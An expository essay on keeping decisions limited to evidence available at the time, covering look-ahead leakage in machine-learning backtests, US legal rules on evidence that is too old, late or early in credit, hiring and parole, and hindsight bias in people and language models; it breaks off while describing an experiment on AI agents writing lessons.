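# Temporal Admissibility of Evidence in AI Decisions and How to Enforce It

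## What it means for a decision to use only what was known at the time

Evidence is temporally admissible if the decision-maker could already read it on the date of the decision and no rule about its age or the order of its disclosure excludes it. This requirement matters to banks testing a lending model on old applications, investors replaying a trading strategy, and courts judging whether a doctor acted reasonably on what the doctor knew. Computers make it easy to break because databases and search engines hold old records alongside later ones. A breach is usually called look-ahead, which means using information in a real or simulated decision that became available only after the decision date.

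### One loan application

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan on 3 March 2025 and the bank decides the same day, which we call the decision date. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) lists what a lender typically holds at that point: income statements, tax information, an overview of assets and debts, a household budget, the purpose of the loan, and data from credit registries and bureaus. The applicant's file keeps growing after the decision. Each item in it has a reference time, which is the moment or period the item describes, and an availability time, which is when the bank could first read it. The dates below are invented.

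| Item in the file | Reference time | Availability time | Admissible on 3 March 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | 2023 | October 2024 | Yes |
| Official forecast of unemployment | 2026 | December 2024 | Yes |
| Applicant's household budget | February 2025 | 3 March 2025 | Yes |
| Missed payment on another bank's credit card | 20 February 2025 | 14 March 2025, with the credit bureau's update | No |
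| Corrected unemployment rate | January 2025 | June 2025 | No |
| Days behind on this loan | November 2025 | November 2025 | No |
| Whether the borrower defaults within 12 months | March 2025 to March 2026 | March 2026 at the latest | No |

A bank that admitted every item describing the time before 3 March, and excluded the rest, would get three rows wrong. It would admit the missed card payment and the corrected unemployment rate, which nobody at the bank could have seen by then, and exclude the forecast for 2026, which had been on the statistics office's website since December. *CastFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, likewise allows a forecast of a future period if it has already been published, but not the actual figure for that period.

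The unemployment rate is the trickiest row. The office probably published a first figure for January before the bank decided, and that figure was admissible. The corrected figure has the same name and reference time, and is often the only one left in the database. A dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections, is called a vintage.

### The condition

Write t for the decision date and a(x) for the availability time of an item x. The information set at t is everything the decision-maker could have read by then:

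I(t) = { x : a(x) ≤ t }

The decision at t may depend only on I(t). What "depend" means here takes some pinning down, and Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, does it by comparing two worlds. Let w and w′ be any two worlds that agree on every item with a(x) ≤ t. They may differ in any way at all on items that arrive later. If D is the decision, then the condition is:

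if I(t) is the same in w and w′, then D(t) is the same in w and w′

Fonseca took this form from computer security, where a program satisfies non-interference if changing secret data never changes what an ordinary user sees. Here, future events take the place of the secret data. Our borrower repays on schedule in one world and stops paying in August in the other. The two worlds are identical up to 3 March, so the bank has to give the same answer in both.

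The condition does not depend on reference time, the period that a piece of evidence describes. In Fonseca's example, a figure about period t−1 becomes knowable only at t+5, so using it at t is look-ahead even though it describes an earlier period.

The condition allows a decision to predict later events correctly, but not to depend on them. A bank that correctly refuses the loan meets the condition if it would also have refused in the world where the borrower repays. The condition applies to training data as well as the application form. If the bank's scoring model learned from other people's loans whose outcomes emerged after 3 March, different outcomes would have produced a different model and perhaps a different decision for this applicant. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) note in *PaMIR*, a collection of public loan datasets, that dividing loans by calendar date alone lets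 later outcomes into the training data, because a loan issued shortly before the dividing date resolves after it.

Being able to read a piece of information before the deadline may not be enough, because the decision-maker also needs time to act on it. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) studies traders who bid in British electricity auctions, and subtracts an "action margin" from the closing time to cover the minutes a trader needs to process a new forecast and submit orders. With a margin Δ, the condition on availability becomes a(x) ≤ t − Δ. A few minutes can matter, since a trader who misses one weather forecast may have to use another that is six hours older.

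A computer can run the comparison of two worlds. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the later part of a stock-price history and reran two versions of a trading model. The results changed for the version that smoothed prices with averages that included days after the decision, but not for the version that used no later prices. A test like this can reveal a violation but cannot prove there is none, because that requires analyzing the pipeline itself.

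### Features, labels and scores

Most of the decisions at issue here involve machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The inputs for each example are its features, and the outcome to predict is its label. In the loan file, the tax assessment and the budget are features, and the label is default within 12 months, where default includes falling more than 90 days behind. Developers fit the model on training data and measure its performance on test data, which they hold back to estimate how well the model will handle new cases. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the measured performance is usually too high when information crosses between the two. Its example is a paper, since retracted, that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people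 from brain scans.

A language model is a machine-learning system that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and can then answer questions or draft documents. Its parametric memory is what it retains from that training and can use without being given a document.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, measures how well a model ranks cases. In lending, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half, as Baranovski (2026) defines it in *One Curve, Different Weights*. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On loans from the peer-to-peer lender Bondora, Liashkov and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.768 from the 46 features a lender could have known when scoring the application. From 30 columns filled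 in later, which no lender could have used at that point, they obtained 1.000.

The Brier score evaluates probability forecasts by averaging (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. In a pair of forecasts from *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), two models put the same event at 0.55 and 0.95. Both predict "yes", but they score 0.2025 and 0.0025 if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it does not.

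For rare events, 0.25, the score for an even guess, is much too easy a standard. If 10% of borrowers default, a lender who gives every applicant a 10% risk scores 0.09 without distinguishing between applicants. Some papers, including *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, on which an even guess between two outcomes scores 0.5.

### Live decisions, backtests and retrospective judgements

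What the condition demands in practice depends on where the decision-maker stands in time.

A live decision cannot use later information. The bank on 3 March cannot see November's arrears, and an electricity trader at closing time sees only forecasts that are already out. But the evidence can still be too old, or it can reach the decision-maker too early, as when an employer reads a criminal record before the stage at which a rule allows it. Brunholm and colleagues observe that loan application data are rarely refreshed, so a model that relies on them will miss a borrower's later job loss. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can make a language model give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly with no documents. In a second experiment, models were given the same evidence with two different current dates, one while the evidence still held and one after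 something newer had replaced it. Across 50 such cases, changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the evidence also included the period for which it applied, one large model, Qwen-72B, switched its answer correctly in all 50.

A backtest replays past decisions to see how a system would have done. An analyst who opens our loan file in December 2026 finds every row of the table filled in and must remember to hide the last four. If the analyst slips, the backtest uses information that wasn't available at the time, which is called look-ahead, and may make the system look better than it will perform in use. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of this effect by changing one rule at a time. Without look-ahead, a simple linear model trading large US stocks had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.68. When they let it trade at the day's opening price while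 already knowing that day's high, low, close and volume, the ratio rose by 21.65, an absurd figure from a rule they meant to be impossible to follow. Rescaling the same model's inputs with statistics from the whole period is also look-ahead, but it added 0.00, so knowing that a violation occurred tells you very little about the size of its effect.

Look-ahead does not always make a model seem more accurate. Alfalah examined an archive that labels each weather-driven forecast with the time its weather model started, although clients receive the forecast hours later. A query for the latest run issued before an auction closed could therefore return a forecast that nobody had yet received. At one of the two auctions he studied, this happened on more than 99% of days for six of ten weather-model configurations. The effect on apparent accuracy ranged from a 9% loss to a 24% gain. A model trained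 on forecasts fresher than any trader had will get older ones in live use, and can do worse there for no visible reason.

A retrospective judgement is an assessment of somebody else's past decision, such as an audit, an appeal or a finding of negligence. The person judging usually knows the outcome, and often needs to, which creates a risk of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model and physicians rated the decisions that medical AI systems made at successive points in 300 patient cases. The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis but saw only the evidence released up to the point they were rating. The language model was also instructed not to penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. Among the cases from one teaching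 hospital that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% had included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, so an acceptable diagnosis was poor evidence that the decisions leading to it were good.

This design is a compromise, strictly speaking, because the language model also worked from a list of risks that physicians had written for the patient's actual disease. If the same early evidence had been followed by a different final diagnosis, the model would have had a different list and might have rated the same decision differently. Chen and colleagues accept this because knowing the diagnosis reveals dangers that people missed at the time. That seems defensible if the reviewer uses the outcome only to decide where to look, though it is hard to limit its influence to that.

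A language model's memory of later events matters in backtests and retrospective judgements, but not in live decisions. For a live decision on 3 March 2025, the model's training text must have ended earlier, so anything it learned from that text was available in time, though it may be out of date. If the same model is used to replay a decision from 2015, its training text covers most of the following decade. Giving it only documents from 2015 does not remove what it learned from later text, and Fonseca concedes that inspecting the code cannot rule out this kind of leak. The test of two worlds shows why: if later events had gone differently, the training text would have been different, and so would the model.

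Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, illustrate look-ahead with a request to describe Twitter as of 1 May 2015. A proper answer describes a service with 140-character messages, run by Dick Costolo. Leading models mention Elon Musk's purchase in 2022 and the new name, X. Ding and colleagues treat memory of later facts as a precondition for look-ahead, not as a failure in itself, since a model can have memorized a later fact and still leave it out. They also count a correct prediction as a failure if it rests on a later fact. Any forecasting test that replays past events is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have recalled the outcome instead of predicting it. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* examines how models' scores on 3,000 prediction-market questions with known answers vary with when the events occurred relative to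 the end of each model's training text.

### How later information gets in

There are six main routes, and our loan could fall victim to any of them:

- The mind of the reviewer. Someone who knows that the borrower defaulted finds the warning signs in the application plainer than they were.
- The input data. A column such as days behind on the loan carries the outcome that the model is supposed to predict, which is called target leakage.
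- The outcome labels and the choice of cases. An analyst trains on defaults that had not yet happened by the decision date, or keeps only the loans that had finished by the time of the study.
- The storage and joining of tables. The database has overwritten January's unemployment rate with the correction from June, or a query attaches the newest credit-bureau record to the application instead of the newest one on 3 March.
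- Web search. A search for news from before March 2025 returns an old page that somebody has since edited.
- The parametric memory of a language model. Nobody has to supply anything by mistake for this to happen. If the borrower was a company whose collapse made the newspapers, a model trained on those newspapers may already know about it when the analyst asks whether to lend.

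## Legal rules on which evidence counts at which date in credit, hiring and parole

American law excludes evidence that comes too late, is too old or comes too early. Evidence that reached the bank after 3 March 2025 came too late for its loan decision. A twelve-year-old bankruptcy is too old for an ordinary credit report, and a criminal record comes too early if a federal agency requests it before making a job offer. Each exclusion applies only to a particular decision, so evidence that one decision-maker must ignore may be allowed for another, or for the same decision-maker a month later.

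### Too old

The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars credit bureaus and other companies that compile reports on consumers from sharing most negative information after seven years. *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* (15 U.S.C. 1681c) sets the age limits, each with its own start date.

| Adverse item | The clock starts at | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | The court's order for relief or adjudication | 10 years |
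| Civil suit, civil judgment or arrest record | Date of entry | 7 years, or until the time limit for suing expires, if that is later |
| Paid tax lien | Date of payment | 7 years |
| Debt sent to collection or written off | 180 days after the borrower fell behind | 7 years |
| Criminal conviction | (none) | No limit |
| Most other adverse items | Date of the item | 7 years |

Whether a lender sees a debt can depend on when the seven-year reporting period starts. If someone stopped paying a credit card on 1 January 2018 and the card company later wrote the debt off, the period began around the end of June 2018. A credit bureau could still report the debt on 3 March 2025, but not in August. Selling the debt to a collection agency does not restart the period.

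The age limits do not apply to a report for a loan of $150,000 or more, a life insurance policy of that size, or a job paying $75,000 or more. If someone with an old bankruptcy applied for a car loan and a large mortgage on the same day, only the mortgage lender could receive a report of the bankruptcy. The limits bind the company that compiles the report, not the lender, so a bank that lost money on the applicant in 2012 may still check its own records. The exceptions suggest that Congress thought old debts were still useful to lenders in judging applicants. The limits give up some predictive accuracy so that people can recover from past trouble.

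Time limits on what credit reports can include can also cause errors in backtests. If an analyst replays a 2020 loan decision using a credit report ordered in 2025, the report will omit a debt that the borrower stopped paying in 2016, even though the lender saw it and it was admissible in 2020. The new report will also include later evidence that was not admissible on the decision date.

### Too late

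Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits the reasons a lender can give for refusing credit to those it had when it refused. The lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either give its main reasons or explain how to ask for them. Suppose the bank had refused our applicant on 3 March and written its letter on 20 March, after the credit bureau had added the missed card payment. The bank may not cite that payment, even though it might well be the most convincing reason in the file, because the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

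An appendix to the regulation, in the copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, also warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on a standard form when it is not the actual reason. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But the CFPB's interpretation does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

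The decision date can come earlier than a lender expects. Under the CFPB's commentary, if someone enquires about a mortgage and the lender tells them a past bankruptcy rules them out, the lender has already refused an application and must give that person a notice.

In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), the late evidence concerned conduct that occurred before the employer's decision but that the employer discovered only afterward. The company dismissed McKennon at 62, after some thirty years of work, and she sued for age discrimination. In pretrial testimony, she admitted that in her last year she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home. The company argued that it would have dismissed her at once had it known, and the lower courts threw out her case. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge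 it did not have".

The Court still allowed the copying to limit McKennon's remedy. It held that an employer should generally not have to take an employee back, or pay for future lost earnings, if it can prove that the misconduct alone would have led it to dismiss her. Back pay would normally run from the dismissal to the day the employer found out about the misconduct. The dismissal and the remedy were separate decisions, and the copying was known only by the time of the second.

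Police cases raise the same problem under much greater time pressure. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction starting, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer named Connor thought this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Police handcuffed and injured Graham before Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not "with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". It reasoned that officers often must make split-second decisions in tense, changing circumstances. The rule can also count against an officer, because a gun that police find in the boot afterwards cannot justify force that looked unreasonable without it.

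Some lower courts then excluded too much, considering only the seconds in which the officer faced a threat. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a fatal shooting during a traffic stop, and told courts not to put on "chronological blinders". What the officer had seen earlier in the encounter counts as evidence because it was available to the officer at the moment of the shooting.

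If a hospital adds an alarm to a ward after a patient dies there, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the patient's family from using the alarm to prove that the hospital had been negligent. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since a careful owner would also make one after a pure accident. The committee quoted a nineteenth-century English judge's objection to the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the committee found more persuasive, was that people might put off making things safer if the improvement could be used against them in court. This reason would apply even if repairs were strong evidence of negligence. The family may still use the alarm for other purposes, such as showing that an alarm was feasible if the hospital disputes it.

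### Too early

The Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019 bars federal agencies, and contractors hiring for federal work, from asking about an applicant's criminal history before making a conditional offer, with exceptions that include law enforcement posts and jobs with access to classified information. The restriction depends on the stage of hiring rather than on the record's reference time or availability time, so it applies even if the record is years old and already in a public database.

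After the conditional offer, the agency may ask for the record and may withdraw the offer because of it. The applicant still gains in two ways. First, somebody has had to read the rest of the application on its merits. Second, if the agency withdraws the offer after seeing nothing new except the record, everyone can tell that the record was the reason, which they couldn't if the agency had read everything together.

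Under a similar rule in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a nationwide credit bureau that knows a debt is for a veteran's medical care must leave it out of reports until a year after the treatment. This gives the Department of Veterans Affairs time to settle the bill. Most other adverse items covered by the Act become inadmissible as they age.

### Parole and the TIGER score

A parole board makes a fresh decision at each hearing. Whatever a prisoner has done since the last hearing is admissible, and is often the best reason for holding another. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* directs the state's parole committee to consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, and any education or training.

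The same statute keeps many prisoners from reaching that stage. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 August 2024, the committee can grant parole only to someone whom an approved assessment tool rates as low risk. The tool is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that most of its inputs are facts a prisoner can no longer change, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and that nothing a prisoner does in prison towards rehabilitation counts towards the score.

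Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, the prison told him in a letter that his moderate risk score made him ineligible. A parole violation connected with a 1994 drug conviction had weighed heavily in that score. A credit bureau would have had to drop most unpaid debts that old two decades earlier. Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar history, had his hearing in 2021, when the score was only one factor. His warden praised his progress, a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him, he had kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years. His success does not show that his rating was wrong, since many people rated moderate never reoffend. But the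 board no longer hears testimony like his warden's about prisoners with that rating, because they are ineligible for parole.

State documents make this account slightly less clear. A 2024 Louisiana parole rule, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, describes an assessment that includes both static (fixed) and dynamic (changeable) factors and identifies a prisoner's risk and the programs he needs. That would fit ProPublica's account if the changeable factors bear mainly on needs, but the rule does not say whether they do. The committee's policy from the Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections (2024) lists both program participation and the risk assessment as things to consider, which resembles the older practice more than the new law.

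The case for TIGER is that it predicts better than its predecessor. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build TIGER, puts its accuracy at 80% or more, against 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers used 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 released prisoners. But we cannot tell from TIGER's accuracy alone whether including conduct in prison would improve its predictions. One of its creators told ProPublica that the purpose was to find out which prisoners needed counselling, treatment or training. Texas also has a risk score, but the guidelines of the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles state that the score does not mandate a decision either way.

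Conduct after sentencing still counts in Louisiana, but mostly against the prisoner. Under the statute, a major disciplinary offence in the three years before the eligibility date rules out parole, while good behaviour cannot make up for a moderate score. According to the Louisiana Legislature's summary of the amendment, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the committee may also cancel a parole it has already granted, for any reason it thinks appropriate, until the prisoner signs the certificate and leaves. It can therefore act on new unfavourable evidence until release. After a refusal, it must wait at least five years before rehearing many violent and sexual offence cases, so new evidence in the prisoner's favour may not be considered for years.

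The low-risk condition is still law. The Legislature amended the statute twice in 2025 but kept the condition. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) lists a low-risk rating among the existing requirements for people imprisoned for crimes they committed as juveniles. That act took effect in August 2026. In May of that year, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described a parole board that had lost much of its power to an algorithm.

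Louisiana paroled 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, according to ProPublica's January 2026 follow-up. TIGER accounts for only part of this drop. The new law also requires a unanimous vote in every case, Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members, and the low-risk condition did not apply for the first seven months. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also points to a change in the prison population, with the share convicted of violent offences rising from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between August and mid-December 2024, which is the most direct measure of the score's effect. About 13,000 prisoners had moderate or high ratings, though many were not eligible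 for parole anyway.

According to the annual report, some prisoners whose scores bar them from a parole hearing must still be released later under the state's rules on time off for good behaviour. The board has begun reviewing information about their risks and needs when deciding how to supervise them after release, but it still cannot use that information to decide whether they should leave earlier.

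Legal scholars told ProPublica that the TIGER condition may violate the constitutional ban on *ex post facto* laws, which increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Courts have ruled both ways on related Louisiana rules. In a judgment published by Justia (2014), the Louisiana Supreme Court found that the state could not retroactively take away a prisoner's chance to earn time off for good behaviour, because this created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto* (Clarke) reports a 2013 federal ruling that let the state make it harder to get a hearing on shortening a sentence. The TIGER condition resembles the rule in the first case because it removes eligibility outright, and the rule in the second because release was always at a board's discretion.

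### What a model that reads the whole file must do

A single date on each document is not enough to apply these rules. Let a(x) be the availability time of an item x, as before. Let r(x) be the date from which the rules allow this decision-maker to use it, and e(x) the date on which it becomes too old. The item is admissible at decision date t if

max(a(x), r(x)) ≤ t ≤ e(x)

For most evidence, r(x) is no later than a(x), and e(x) never arrives. But for a criminal record in federal hiring, r(x) is the date of the conditional offer. For a bankruptcy in an ordinary credit report, e(x) is ten years after the court's order, though a report for a $400,000 mortgage has no such limit. Admissibility also depends on what the evidence is used to prove. Evidence that a hospital installed an alarm after an injury never becomes admissible to prove negligence, but a court may admit it immediately to show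 that an alarm was feasible. Software that applies these rules therefore needs both the date of the decision and the question the model is answering as inputs.

It also has to apply them before the model reads anything. A recruiter can leave a criminal record unopened, but a language model that receives the application and the record together has both in its input when it starts to answer. Its recommendation may depend on the record even if its explanation never mentions it, and telling the model to disregard the record doesn't remove it from the input. The safer design for federal hiring is to give the model the application alone, save its recommendation, and supply the record in a separate step after the offer. A developer can also compare the model's recommendations with and without the record, applying Fonseca's comparison of two worlds to a document that already exists.

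Removing the document may still leave traces of it. A three-year gap in an employment history can suggest a prison sentence, and a summary score calculated years ago can still reflect a bankruptcy that is now too old to count. This problem is likely to be worse for a model than for a clerk, because the excluded items often predict the outcome, and training for accuracy rewards any pattern that acts as a proxy for them.

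Regulation B raises a different problem, because a lender that asks a language model to explain a refusal from two weeks ago gets a new explanation, perhaps based on a file that has since grown. That explanation may be sensible and well written but misstate why the credit was refused. The lender needs to have kept the inputs as they were at the time of the decision, and to check that each stated reason affected the result, for example by rerunning the model with that factor changed.

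In parole, developers need to check whether a model ignores later evidence that it should consider. Tests for look-ahead cannot detect this problem, because a score that uses only facts from before the sentence will always pass them. A developer can instead keep the file fixed up to the last hearing, vary what the prisoner did afterwards, and see whether the model's answer ever changes. Going by ProPublica's account of TIGER's inputs, taking more classes or completing drug treatment would not change a prisoner's TIGER risk rating.

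## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of people and language models

When a parole board releases someone who then commits another crime, whoever reviews the decision usually knows about the crime before opening the file. Hindsight bias makes the crime look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by the information available at the time.

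A reviewer can have either bias without the other. Someone who accepts that the risk of reoffending was only 15%, but thinks worse of the vote because the man reoffended, shows only outcome bias. Usually the two occur together. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a pedestrian and the other gets home safely. People blame the first driver more, partly because the accident makes them think his drive was riskier.

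### Experiments on people

Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Readers who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the account. He gave other groups different endings, and each group tended to find its own ending more likely. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave it too high a probability.

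Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision lower if he died than if he recovered. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings depended on them. With gambles, students even judged a choice to be better when the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly.

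In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether warning jurors about hindsight reduces its effect on their judgement. One group decided whether a city should pay to staff a drawbridge through the winter as a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group acted as jurors after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group heard the same case as jurors but were also warned about hindsight and advised to consider how events might have gone differently, and 56% found the city negligent. The Supreme Court's instruction in *Graham v. Connor* also asks judges and juries to avoid hindsight, but jurors who were warned in this study failed to do so.

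Almeida and colleagues report on other remedies that Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń tried in 2023. In one experiment, people estimated the risk in a story before learning whether it ended badly, so that they could refer back to their earlier estimate. A bad ending still raised their later judgements of probability, negligence, blame and punishment by 0.46 to 0.83 standard deviations. Showing people both endings side by side worked better. The effect on negligence fell to 0.26 standard deviations, and the effects on recklessness and probability were no larger than that, but the ending still affected blame and punishment more.

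The effect can also last. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants made one judgement with hindsight and one as if they did not know the outcome, in either order. Two weeks later, they all judged again as if they did not know it. Those who had made the hindsight judgement second rated the true outcome 63% likely, compared with 54% for the others.

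Hindsight bias is one of the best-documented effects in psychology, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. But it does not appear in every measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable the outcome was went down.

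### When the outcome is evidence

Brian Hedden (2019) argues in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* that this kind of shift is generally rational. A reviewer is rarely certain what evidence was available beforehand, or how strongly it pointed to a particular outcome. Evidence tends to point towards the truth, so learning that something happened is a reason to think the evidence for it was stronger than it seemed. Hedden applies this even to a reviewer who read the evidence correctly, since that reviewer could not have been sure the reading was correct.

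We can work out how large the shift should be. Suppose a reviewer reads a parole file without knowing what happened next, and is unsure what probability p of reoffending the file supports. The reviewer's estimate is the average of the values that seem possible, written E[p]. After learning that the man reoffended, the reviewer should move to

E[p | reoffended] = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

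where Var(p), the variance of p, measures the reviewer's uncertainty about how to read the file. If 10% and 40% seem equally good readings, the estimate starts at 25% and should rise to 34%. A reviewer who is certain that the file supports 25% should not move at all.

By this formula, Fischhoff's first experiment does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. A reader could rationally go from 34% to 57% if their uncertainty about p had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, which isn't absurd for someone who had just heard of the war. Rare disasters justify proportionally larger shifts. Someone who put the risk of a flood at 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, should double it to 10% after a flood. Part of the difference between Kamin and Rachlinski's groups may therefore have been reasonable.

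The defence is weaker for Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked people what they themselves would have thought, because how a war ended is at best weak evidence of that. It is weakest for Baron and Hershey's patient. The students knew the risk was 8% and understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so one death should hardly have changed their view of the decision.

Hedden's argument is about what was foreseeable, so it is not enough by itself to reply that courts and review boards want to know what was foreseeable, not what was true. But the decision-maker could not have used the outcome, and a reviewer who can read the original evidence closely has much less to learn from the outcome.

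A parole board member votes to release a prisoner whose risk of reoffending is 15%, estimated from thousands of earlier releases. Eight months later, the former prisoner commits a burglary. The board should count the burglary when it next estimates the risk for a similar prisoner, because the burglary is known by then. But it is almost no evidence that the member voted wrongly, because about one in seven releases at that level of risk will end in a new crime even if every vote is right.

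Hedden's argument is stronger if the file contained a psychiatric report that could be read as a warning, or if the reviewer has only part of what the member saw. In either case, the burglary makes it somewhat more likely that the member missed something, and gives the reviewer a good reason to look for it. If the reviewer finds a letter about threats the man had made, the letter counts against the member only if it arrived before the vote.

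A reviewer who raises the estimate after a failure must also lower it after a success. In the earlier example, it should fall from 25% to 22% if the man stays out of trouble. A board that reopens only the cases that ended badly will never lower its estimates, so its members will look more careless than they were.

### Language models that see the outcome

Almeida and colleagues gave Kneer and Skoczeń's stories to four models from 2023. Each model estimated the risk, was told that the story ended neutrally or badly, and then made six judgements about the probability of harm and the protagonist's conduct. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, a bad ending shifted these judgements by between 1.43 and 5.97 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.83 in people. The models' answers varied about half as much as people's, which roughly doubles an effect measured in standard deviations but doesn't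 explain the whole gap. Gemini Pro gave usable answers in only 28 of 100 trials, and the ending changed only its judgements of probability.

Showing both endings together, the remedy that had worked best in people, had mixed results:

- GPT-4's judgements of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between the endings. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable trials. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one.
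- Claude 2.1 still judged the protagonist more negligent after the bad ending, by 1.73 standard deviations instead of 5.77, but the effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37.
- Llama 2 became more sensitive to the ending on every measure except one of the two probability judgements.

Those models are long out of date. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer ones on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely each outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after learning it. When told to set the known outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overcorrected, rating it slightly less likely than when they didn't know what had happened. The instruction had an effect, since removing it raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 percentage points and Flash's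 by 0.85 at its high reasoning setting.

Asking Flash for five weighted estimates instead of one, at the same setting, moved its answers about 4.5 points towards the known outcome. Jhang's results look much better than the older ones, but we cannot attribute the whole improvement to newer models, because Jhang asked about the likelihood of ordinary events, not about negligence or blame. The situations also came from a public dataset, so the models may have been trained on them.

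Medical records are a harder test because they mix later evidence with earlier evidence instead of giving one labelled outcome. *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements of clinical timelines and, according to Jhang's summary, found shifts consistent with hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues, whose physicians rated medical AI systems at successive points in a case, also gave those systems all the objective evidence from the whole case and asked them to decide as of an earlier point. They label a decision "hindsight reliance" if it explicitly relies on evidence not yet available at that point. The label therefore misses a system that orders the right scan because of a later blood test but gives another reason.

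### Lessons from bad luck

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may write lessons from past work and read them before its next task. If it mistakes bad luck for a bad decision, the mistake can affect later sessions. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 models in 256 invented situations. Each situation offered two tools for the same job, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson. In a new session, the same model saw the full success record, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

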